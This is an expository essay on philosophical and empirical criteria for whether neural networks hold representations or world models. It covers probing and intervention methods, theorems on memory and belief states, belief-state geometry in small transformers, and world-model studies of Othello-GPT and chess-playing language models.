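A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same information from the input. Suppose a network receives a pendulum's position at regular intervals, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in its activations. The speed would not count as learned, because a linear function can estimate it from the input by dividing the difference between the last two positions by the time between them. A general theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, which Li and colleagues cite, shows that for a system with *n* variables, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of one suitable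 quantity are typically enough to reconstruct the full state, though perhaps in a distorted form. A network that merely kept its recent inputs could therefore seem to have modelled the whole system.

They also exclude pictures that a simple function could read from the output, because the task then makes the picture almost inevitable. They call a picture that passes this check "emergent." Halfway along the dark corridor, the agent steps forward whichever light it saw, so its memory of the light is emergent. At the junction, the agent's turn reveals which light it saw, so the same memory no longer counts as emergent. The rule makes sense for researchers looking for surprising structure, but it is less helpful for deciding when a task forces a network to represent something, because in the forced cases the output often eventually depends on the hidden fact.

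For a world model to be "causal", changes in it must also predict changes in some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts. The first contains a perfect world model, but the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe would find the world model, but the world model would explain nothing about what the network does.

### Five cases

Few of these writers discuss all of the cases below, so most of the verdicts are inferences from their criteria. The stored copy is a buffer of past inputs that the rest of the network uses. The remembered cue might be the light in the corridor, if the agent later uses it to choose a turn, pick a key and answer a question. In the last row, "input" means everything the system has received so far.

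| Criterion | Thermostat | Watt's governor | Readable but unused activation | Stored copy of past inputs | Remembered cue with several uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a relay (Ramsey) | No | No | No | Only as part of a model | Only as part of a model |
| Explains success (Dretske, Shea) | Borderline | Borderline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guides many actions (Sterelny) | No | No | No | Only if it has several uses | Yes |
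| Information and use (Harding, Yetman) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Level reached (Baker and colleagues) | Used | Used | Usable | Used | Used |
| Learned world model (Li and colleagues) | No | No | Possibly, but not causal | No | No, if the cue was plain to see |

The thermostat does surprisingly well on the tests for representations in networks. Its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, and if someone clamps the strip, the heater stops responding to the room. The strip can also misrepresent the temperature. If a lamp beside the thermostat warms the strip while the room is cold, the heater stays off, and cooling the strip to the room's temperature corrects the mistake. The beliefs an observer can attribute to a thermostat are a separate matter, because they don't depend on what the strip is like. The governor passes for similar reasons. Yetman probably doesn't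 want this result, having introduced representations by contrasting them with reflexes and feedback loops, and cited van Gelder. It is less of a problem for Harding, who warned philosophers not to treat the criteria as necessary and sufficient.

Both devices are borderline cases of representation on Dretske's and Shea's accounts. Designers chose the strip because it bends with heat, so it has the function of indicating temperature, but it gets that function only from the designers' purposes. Shea also requires internal processes, and a single strip hardly has any.

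Ramsey and Sterelny set different conditions for counting a remembered cue as a representation. A unit that switches on with the light, stays on along the corridor and then causes a left turn could be just a link in a causal chain, like a slow domino. Giving it more effects doesn't obviously change that, since one domino can knock over three others. For Ramsey, the agent would have to use the cue within something like a map of the maze. Sterelny's test is easier to pass, but a fixed set of effects still isn't enough, because how the agent uses the cue must depend on its other information and its goals.

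Li and colleagues reject the same cue for a different reason. If the light was visible in an earlier input, a simple function could read it from that input, so the network discovered nothing by keeping it. Their definition covers states that a network had to compute, and in the corridor the network only has to remember the light. Researchers can therefore agree about everything inside a network and still disagree about whether it has a representation or a world model.

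### How probes and interventions mislead

Behaviour alone can't show which of these criteria a system meets, so researchers examine its internal states, usually starting with probes. A probe can show that a state carries information, but not that the system uses it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probes apply to belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals or probabilities.

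A probe can be unreliable even as a test for information. If it is too powerful, it may perform computations that the network itself can't, so researchers prefer small, often linear probes, and some check whether the same kind of probe succeeds on a random transformation of the input. But a small probe may miss information in a more complicated format, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

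A probe can also find the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on statements like those in their training, but when the researchers inserted negations, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies that such a state still carries information about truth indirectly, as activity in the visual cortex carries information about objects by way of patterns on the retina. That is a fair point about information, but a correlation that fails when statements are negated is a poor basis for saying that the network represents truth.

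Interventions test whether a network uses the information in its activations. But the same activations can carry information about several properties, so an edit aimed at one may damage another. Harding gives the example of researchers who try to erase information about whether a noun is singular and unknowingly disrupt the model's analysis of the whole sentence. Researchers can guard against this by checking that probes for other properties still give the same results, and by comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, but they can't check every property. If two properties always occur together, there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

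Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a network keeps two copies of the cue and either is enough, erasing one changes nothing, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the cue. Unlike neuroscientists, they can rerun the same network on the same input, erasing the first copy, then the second, then both, but only if they suspect that there is a second copy.

A successful intervention on an internal state may still not settle what the state represents. Baker and colleagues point out that scientists still debate what one region of the frog's brain represents, even though they have known for decades that it responds to small moving dark spots and controls the snap at prey.

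### Is the test circular?

Richens and colleagues worry that it is circular to treat an agent's consistent response to edited activations as proof of a world model. One reply is that the agent may not respond as predicted, so the test can fail. Another is that the 2024 theorem behind the worry concerns an agent that chooses well under every change to its environment, while the experiment makes a few changes to the agent's own activations. An agent could turn as predicted after researchers swap its memory of the light, yet choose badly if someone moved the corridor's walls. Passing the test therefore supports the narrower claim that the edited state stores the light cue that the agent uses to choose its turn. It neither presupposes nor establishes a full causal model.

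The test is circular when researchers choose the edit by its effect. If they search through possible changes to the activations until one makes the agent turn right, the right turn is no evidence that they found its memory of the light. A better method is to locate the memory with a probe halfway along the corridor, using only the record of which light was on, and to predict the turn before making the edit. If the agent uses the cue in several ways, a stricter test is possible. An edit chosen only for its effect on the turn should, if it changes the agent's memory of the light, also change which key the agent picks and what it answers about the light.

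## When hidden facts force a network to keep a memory

At the dark junction, an agent with no memory of the light must turn the same way whichever light it saw, or choose at random. Philosophers can disagree about whether the missing state would count as a representation and still agree on what the agent loses without it. Nayebi's proof of a general version of that calculation is the strongest argument so far that success can require an internal state. The proof covers agents that act partly at random and do well only on average, and it answers a question Richens and colleagues left open about agents that see only part of their world.

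### The price of forgetting

The theorem is about an agent that bets on the results of tests. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that may follow, such as turning left and then finding the goal. The agent bets for or against the event before the actions take place, and succeeds if it bet correctly. In the corridor, betting that a left turn won't lead to the goal amounts to turning right.

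Take two histories that end in the same observation. After one of them the event has a probability of at least ½ + *γ*, and after the other at most ½ − *γ*, so a well-informed agent would make opposite bets. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet for the event equally often after each. If it does so with probability *b*, it bets wrongly with probability 1 − *b* after one history and *b* after the other. These always add up to one, so no choice of *b* helps. An agent that always bet wrongly would have a regret of at least

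*c*(*γ*) = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*),

and an agent that merges the histories has at least half of that, averaged over the two. If the agent merges only some pairs of histories, the bound shrinks in proportion:

average regret ≥ *q* · *c*(*γ*)/2.

Here *q* is the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair and test, the agent has merged two histories that call for opposite bets.

In the corridor, a left turn is correct with probability 0.9 after a light on the left and 0.1 after a light on the right, so *γ* is 0.4 and *c*(*γ*) is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. An agent that always forgets the light has *q* = 1 and a regret of at least 0.44. The forgetful agent is right 50% of the time and the best agent 90% of the time, so calculating the regret directly gives the same figure, 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44.

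The loss depends on how informative the light is:

| Reliability of the light | *γ* | Regret from forgetting it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Researchers can also use the bound in reverse, to calculate from an agent's regret the largest share of pairs it can have merged. If an agent in the 90% corridor has an average regret of 0.05, it can have merged at most 11% of the pairs. It might, for example, lose track of the light only in the longest corridors.

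These figures weight the two histories equally, but in a real environment one may be more common than the other. Suppose the light is on the left 99 times in 100. An agent that ignores it and always turns left succeeds 89.2% of the time, against 90% for the best agent, so forgetting the light lowers its success rate by less than one percentage point. Training in such a place would do little to make a network remember the light. Nayebi therefore requires tests in which each bet is clearly right reasonably often. Otherwise a constant response could score well, as it could in the 1970 regulator theorem.

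### Bets that reveal a probability

An agent can make all these bets perfectly without any record of how likely the events are. Nayebi proves this with a world containing a hidden switch, which is in position 0 with probability *r* above one half and never moves. The agent first gets an uninformative signal and then sees the switch's position at every later step. At the start, the best bet on any event is the same whether *r* is 0.6 or 0.9, so even a perfect agent's bets don't reveal *r*. The same is true in the corridor, where the best turn is the same for a 60% light and a 90% light.

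An observer has to offer the agent alternatives to recover the probability. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a stated chance of winning. Suppose the observer offers ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers betting on the event to nine of the lotteries if the event's probability is 0.9, and to six of them if it is 0.6. The fraction of lotteries the agent turns down is the observer's estimate of the probability.

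With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of this estimate is at most twice the agent's average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth for a perfect agent, but the typical error could be as large as 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01. A single lottery at 0.5 is the same as the simple bet, and shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. The method gives predictions one test at a time. To recover a compact rule for how all the predictions change with each new observation, Nayebi has to assume the rule is linear.

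What an agent must remember therefore depends on the bets it will face, and some of Nayebi's further conclusions go beyond what this supports. Nayebi argues that a capable agent must keep track of changing conditions, and compares the lasting states that do so to emotions, which influence many decisions at once. But suppose the goal is usually on the same side as the light and on some days on the opposite side, and a sign at the entrance shows which kind of day it is. An agent that sees the sign and the light together can work out the correct turn immediately, remember that, and forget the kind of day. It must remember the kind of day only if the light comes later. Another corollary, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", shows that an agent facing several separate groups of tests must preserve in memory the distinctions each group needs, but a network could store them all in the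 same units.

### A full record or a mark on the world

The theorem doesn't restrict the form of the memory, which could be the whole history. An agent that records every observation and looks up the light when it reaches the junction merges nothing, so *q* and the bound are both zero. It doesn't have to work out where the goal probably is until it turns. Nayebi describes the required memory as belief-like, which is fair if it means that the memory must preserve certain distinctions, but a full recording preserves all of them. Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no regret must have matching memories, up to a relabelling of the states. That result needs the extra assumption that neither memory draws unnecessary distinctions, which a full recording violates.

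The bound also covers only histories that end in the same observation, and an agent may be able to make those observations differ. Suppose the corridor is wide and the agent can see a wall only when it is close to one. At the entrance, it moves to the wall on the side of the light. It then walks forward beside whichever wall it sees, and at the junction it turns toward that wall. It is right nine times in ten, although it responds only to its current view at every step. Its position in the corridor serves as a memory of where the light was. The robot that Ziemke and Thieme evolved used its position in much the same way. An experimenter could reveal this by carrying the agent to the middle of the corridor after it had seen the light, because its view would then no longer show which way to turn.

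Some trace of the light must therefore remain when the agent reaches the junction. The agent has to store that trace internally only if it can't leave one in its environment, and even an internal trace need not be a belief about the goal.

### When the memory has to be a belief

Recording everything is wasteful if storage is expensive. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth uses that cost to prove a stronger result, about an agent that receives information in two stages and must decide what to keep from the first. The kept information must be equivalent to the agent's belief state, its probabilities for the hidden facts, if four conditions hold:

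- The agent makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the agent needs some of the earlier information when it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, so the agent keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set many different tasks. For any two beliefs the agent might have formed, at least one of these tasks has a different best response under each.

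The proof works in both directions. If two first-stage observations lead to the same belief, the same responses are best after both, so an agent that keeps as little as possible will merge them. If they lead to different beliefs, some later task calls for different responses, so the agent must keep them apart. The memory therefore has exactly one state for each belief. (For simplicity, Wentworth's proof assumes that only one way of responding is best.)

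This example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose the corridor's light appears on the left or right, is bright or dim, and is red or blue, with all eight combinations equally likely. A bright light indicates the correct side 90% of the time and a dim one 60%. The color gives no information about the correct side. At the junction, the agent either must turn or can choose between turning and a lottery with a stated chance of success.

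| What the agent keeps | Bits | If it only has to turn | If it may be offered any lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Poor | Poor |
| The side of the light | 1 | Best possible | Sometimes wrong |
| The probability that left is correct | 2 | Best possible | Best possible |
| A full record, including colour | 3 | Best possible | Best possible |

An agent that remembers only the side can't tell a 90% chance from a 60% chance. If someone offers it a lottery with a 75% chance, it succeeds 75% of the time whether it turns or accepts. An agent that also remembers the brightness can turn after a bright light and take the lottery after a dim one, so it succeeds 82.5% of the time. The agent has to keep the probability because it might be offered a lottery. If it never were, the smallest sufficient memory would be a single bit recording which way to turn. The agent drops the colour because storage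 carries a penalty, and without that penalty it could keep the full record.

Very different histories can also lead to the same belief state. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and passes several lights, each of which independently indicates the correct side 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each light on the left multiplies the odds in favour of left by nine, and each light on the right divides them by nine. After one left light and one right light, the odds are even again, as if the agent had seen nothing. After two left lights and one right light, in any order, the odds are nine to one in favour of left. The agent can forget how many lights it passed and keep only the current odds, because they contain everything the lights revealed about the goal.

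Trained networks only roughly meet Wentworth's conditions. They are rarely optimal, and although a network's size limits what it can store, training doesn't usually penalize it for each bit it stores. Even in the simple maze of *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory*, some successful networks kept more information about the cue than they needed. It takes experiments to determine whether a real network ends up with a belief state.

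### Belief states in small transformers

Predicting a long sequence resembles Wentworth's problem, because each new symbol changes what the network must predict next, and a detail that is irrelevant now may matter several symbols later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to predict the pattern they should find in a network's activations.

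Their data came from hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can keep a belief about the hidden state. If *η* is the list of current probabilities, and the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting *x* and moving from each state to each other state, the belief after seeing *x* is

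*η*′ = *η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*η* *T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. Each state emits its own symbol about 77% of the time and has a 10% chance of changing to another state at each step. An observer who initially considers the states equally likely and sees an A should assign probability 0.85 to the first state and 0.075 to each of the others. A second A raises the 0.85 to 0.97. If the second symbol is a B instead, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Order matters, unlike in the corridor with several lights, because the hidden state may have changed between symbols. If B comes before A, the first two probabilities are swapped.

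Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories of Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from up to ten previous symbols, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its last layer to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal with a typical error of about 0.02.

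A flexible enough fit can produce almost any shape, so several checks tested whether the fractal was an artifact of the fit. The fractal appeared gradually during training and sharpened as the network's predictions improved. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled so that each input was paired with the wrong one, a map fitted to those pairs sent every input to the middle of the triangle.

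These checks show that the pattern is really in the activations, but experiments on Mess3 can't show that the network produces it by tracking a hidden state. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that for this process a linear formula converts beliefs into next-symbol probabilities and back. For instance, the probability of an A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of the first state. A network that represented only the correct next-symbol probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

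Shai and colleagues used a second process that separates the two. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Suppose an observer knows where a group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. That bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is needed to predict the third. If the second bit is 1, the third will be 1 after a first bit of 0 and 0 after a first bit of 1. Optimal prediction of this process involves 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol.

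The transformer represented such beliefs differently. When Shai and colleagues compared pairs of inputs, the distances between the inputs' fitted points closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs, with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is a useless one. Distances between next-symbol probabilities matched much less well, at 0.31. The researchers found the whole pattern only by combining the activations of all the layers. They had expected the last layer to lose some distinctions, since it needs only the next symbol's odds. But a map that can draw on every layer has more freedom to fit, and they describe shuffling and held-out checks only for Mess3. They also didn't edit the activations to test whether the network used the beliefs.

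### What next-symbol training guarantees

A recurrent network can carry the past forward only in its internal state. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that if such a network predicts as well as possible, its state must contain everything about the past that helps predict any future symbol. The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier inputs. In the three-bit process, a transformer could wait until it has to predict the third bit and then look up the first. A transformer built by hand predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear pattern in trained transformers is therefore a finding about training that no theorem required.

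Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Belief State Transformer* that a transformer can predict every next symbol perfectly even when the vector it passes to its output stage isn't enough to predict the rest of the sequence. The same is true of transformers that predict several symbols ahead at once.

A change to the training task can close this gap. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train the transformer to predict the next symbol and also to form internal vectors that are themselves predictable, so that a small additional network can compute the next vector from the current one and the next symbol. If both kinds of prediction are perfect, the current vector must be enough to predict the whole future, because one can compute the odds of the next symbol from it, choose a symbol, compute the next vector, and repeat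 to the end of the sequence.

Both groups call any vector with this property a belief state. This is looser than the usual meaning, because a complete record of the past would also qualify. Their proofs guarantee that the vector contains all the useful information, but any pressure to discard the rest must come from something else, such as the vector's limited size.

### Several hidden processes at once

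Shai and colleagues noted that for any realistic board game, belief states would have more dimensions than a transformer has activations, so it could represent them only in compressed form. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found one kind of compression. The researchers combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single symbol, and nothing in the data marked the symbol as having parts. A belief about all five processes together varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two each, or ten in total. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. As with Mess3, though, each of the five beliefs corresponded exactly to the odds of that process's next output, so the experiment tested how networks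 arrange their predictions, not whether they keep anything beyond them.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, analysed how attention carries out the belief update in small transformers trained on Mess3. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on pairs of simulated agents that respond to each other, and found a separate belief about each agent, with an *R*² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those implied by the new belief. This is much better evidence that the network uses its beliefs than a probe can give, although the replacement worked less well for some other pairs of agents.

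### Large models and short windows

All these networks were trained on the same processes they were later tested on. Balcells and colleagues instead prompted six openly available language models with 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov process. The model had to work out what kind of process it was and track its hidden state. The researchers used 40 processes and designed 30 of them for the study, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data.

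Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. For many of the new processes, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the odds of the next symbol did, and the difference was generally larger where the theory predicted it would be. When the researchers inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the model's predictions changed to fit it. In the later layers, they often fitted it about as well as an unedited model's predictions fit the true belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. Balcells and colleagues caution that every belief also determines the odds of the next symbol, and the part of the belief that does so could alone have changed the predictions.

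In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with standard prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov processes. They argued that the models approximate the best prediction from a short window of recent symbols instead of updating a belief step by step, even where a longer memory would do better.

Part of their evidence comes from a one-layer transformer that they trained on a single process. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched the best linear rule for predicting from the last eight symbols. But a single layer can do little repeated updating, so this result is weaker evidence about deeper networks. They also edited the activations of a larger model, Qwen-3-1.7B. In a process with slow changes and noisy symbols, a probe could read the correct belief from the first few layers, yet replacing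 all the activations there at the final position didn't redirect the output, while edits in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but no such replacement redirected the output.

Of the methods compared, the short-window rule gave the most effective edits across the processes. The comparison somewhat favours that rule, because the quantity inserted for it was already a set of scores for the next symbol, whereas a belief about the hidden state still has to be converted into a prediction. Inserting the correct belief in later layers also steered Qwen.

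The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who updates a belief using only the last three to five symbols, though for some processes the number was as high as eleven. A short window can also give nearly the right belief. In Mess3, if one observer starts out certain that the process is in the first state and another starts out certain that it is in the third, then after three Bs in a row both should be about 98% sure that it is in the second state, and their probabilities for the other states differ by less than one percentage point. Older symbols hardly matter by then, so a network that discards them loses almost no accuracy, and its activations will still look like beliefs when probed.

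The corridor is different because the light appears once and stays relevant until the turn. An agent that keeps the last eight observations performs perfectly if the light is among them. If the corridor is even one step too long, the agent no longer has any record of the light when it reaches the turn, and it has the full regret of 0.44.

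## Whether sequence predictors build a state of the world

A transformer that receives its whole history can look back at a light that appeared early on, but not at something that was never in its input. If a network receives only the moves of a board game and uses the position of the pieces, it must compute that position from the moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games of Othello and then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

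### A board that the moves don't show

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5.

Suppose Black opens a game of Othello with C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. If White replies with C6, D5 is between white discs on C6 and E4 and turns white again. The move list is just "C5, C6", but D5 has changed colour twice although nobody has played there. Its colour affects which moves Black can make next. With D5 white, Black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If D5 were black, D6 would be illegal, while B7 and F3 would be legal.

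Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move. Its main training data came from 20 million games in which a computer chose every move at random from the legal ones. Strategy doesn't help predict such games, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. A second network was trained on human games from a collection of about 140,000. Neither network was given the rules or the grid layout of the board. Each of the 60 playable squares was just a different symbol.

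On games it had not seen, the network trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The network trained on human games did so 5% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, and it had never received those sequences in training.

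This success supports the weakest claim in the first section, that information about the world can be recovered from behaviour. Anyone who knows the rules can infer a good deal about the board from the moves the network predicts.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to determine from the activations whether it was empty, black or white. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, and it was only a little higher, about 27%, on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the network trained on random games and 9.4% on the one trained on human games.

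Probes this powerful might have computed the board themselves from traces of the moves. The untrained network is a check on this, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The more powerful probes still had an error of about 26% on that network, so training had made the board much easier to read. This is good evidence that the trained network's activations encode the board.

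To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one chosen square. They made the change at the latest move and repeated it in several successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both judged against the altered board.

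Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can reach. One example would be the position after C5 and C6, but with a black disc on D5. This leaves White with two discs right after its own move, whereas a legal move always leaves at least three: the new disc, the disc at the other end of the line and a trapped disc between them. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have had no training on such a board. If Othello-GPT uses an encoded board, changing D5 to black in that encoding should make it drop D6 from its predicted moves and add B7 and F3. Across these tests, it averaged 0.06 errors after the edit, against 2.59 without it.

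These results support the strongest claim, that the network uses its representation of the board. They also avoid the circularity discussed in the section on representation, because a probe trained only on board positions determined the edit, and the rules of Othello determined which moves the network should predict afterward. The researchers chose the layers that gave the best results, but that choice doesn't explain why the new predictions fit boards that can't occur in legal play.

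Similar edits showed that, in the network trained on random games, the probability of a move depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal. In the network trained on human games, it also depended on many other squares, as one would expect when players choose moves for strategic reasons.

### Mine and theirs

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the encoding of the board seemed essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found a linear encoding by training linear probes to label discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above that of the non-linear probes.

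The first section's argument about exclusive-or explains how the choice of labels could matter so much. Suppose one part of the activations encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and another encodes whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or if neither is. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, which a linear probe can't compute. The earlier non-linear probes could compute it, and probably did.

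Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the network's task. It predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rules, so this encoding lets it use a single method to find legal moves for either player. People usually describe an Othello board in black and white, and a researcher who had tried only linear probes with those labels might have concluded that the network did not represent the board accurately. It therefore helps to work out what a network needs for its output before deciding what to probe for.

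The linear encoding also let Nanda and colleagues change a disc's owner more simply, by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding a vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. This method has much less freedom than an open-ended search through possible activations, so it is less likely to produce the right moves for the wrong reason.

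Identifying the empty squares requires hardly any computation. A square stays occupied once someone plays there, so a linear function of the move list can identify the empty ones. The network has this information after its first attention step, when a probe can separate empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Under the 2025 definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the colours would count as part of a learned world model but the empty squares would not.

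The network doesn't always complete the board before it finds the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game, most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors, which suggests that the network combines the board with other methods. (It also appears to compute the board itself by many local rules, which the next section discusses.)

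### Other games and other networks

The clearest Othello results came from networks trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that human Othello games had given poorer results because there were too few of them. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games to predict the next character in written records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, with 13 possibilities for each, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

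Karvonen tested whether the network used this board by deleting from its activations a piece it was about to move. With the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 41% were, typically because the network still moved the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct, so it was less precise than the edits in Othello, but the result still supports the claim that the network uses the board.

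In human games, the next move depends on both the player and the position. Karvonen trained a probe on the network's activations to separate players with chess ratings below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Adding a "high skill" vector to the activations barely improved the network's results from the normal starting position, where it already won 70% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. But when each game began with 20 random moves, the vector raised the win rate from 17% to 43%. One explanation is that a random opening resembles play by weak players, so the network predicts that weak moves will follow. This is evidence that the network both encodes player skill and uses it to predict moves, though the vector might represent how sensible the play has been so far instead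 of a player's rating.

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) applied the same kind of probe to networks trained on checkers. The probes read the board better from trained networks than from untrained ones, but the researchers made no edits, so their result supports only the claim that the networks encode the board. Encoding the board did not guarantee that a network could produce valid games. A network trained on random games seldom produced one, yet probes read the board from it about as well as from a network trained on human games.

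Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, they made errors 3% to 6% of the time. This increase is puzzling because, after a legal first move, predicting the second is the same task.

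Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. After this alignment, the activations of different models had a similarity of 69% to 97%. There are good reasons to doubt their view that this is stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, those trained on random games still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so they can't all have been using an accurate representation of the board. Models that process the same list of moves may also develop similar activations just by keeping track of the moves. The study shows from behaviour that several designs can learn to play legally, and it shows that they encode something similar. It didn't edit the activations, so it can't show that the models use what they encode.

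### One network with conflicting rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one of their variants, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped row. This gives the same result as ordinary Othello when the row has one or two discs, but a different result when it has three or more. The same list of moves can then be legal in both games and lead to different boards.

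Linear probes trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as effectively as that game's own probes. This suggests that the network uses a shared encoding rather than a separate board for each game. In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. A single rotation of the activations from the ordinary game was enough to produce nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled one, so the encoding doesn't depend on particular symbols.

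When the two games' rules conflicted, the network added information about which game it was playing, mainly on squares where the two boards would differ. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers. To test these components, they used move lists that were legal in both games and measured how the network divided its predictions between moves allowed only in ordinary Othello and moves allowed only in the variant. The ordinary Othello moves initially received 48%. Steering the components toward ordinary Othello raised this to 68%, and steering them toward the variant cut it to 1%. Steering a similar component had no effect.

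A different variant let players delete trapped discs and place new ones much more freely. Of 20 million training games, only about 19 would still be legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello after ten moves. When the researchers tested sequences that were legal in both, probes in the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Keeping both boards would almost never have improved the network's predictions in training, and the network had largely dropped the less likely board.

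### From the present board to the next one

These experiments all concern state representations, not transition models. Chawla and colleagues make the same distinction and use "world model" only for an encoding of the state.

A network that computes the right disc colours must reflect the rules for flipping discs somewhere in its weights. But fixed weights can compute the present board from past moves without the network's internal state encoding the effect of a move nobody has made. Predicting legal moves doesn't require encoding that effect either, because whether a move is legal depends only on the present board.

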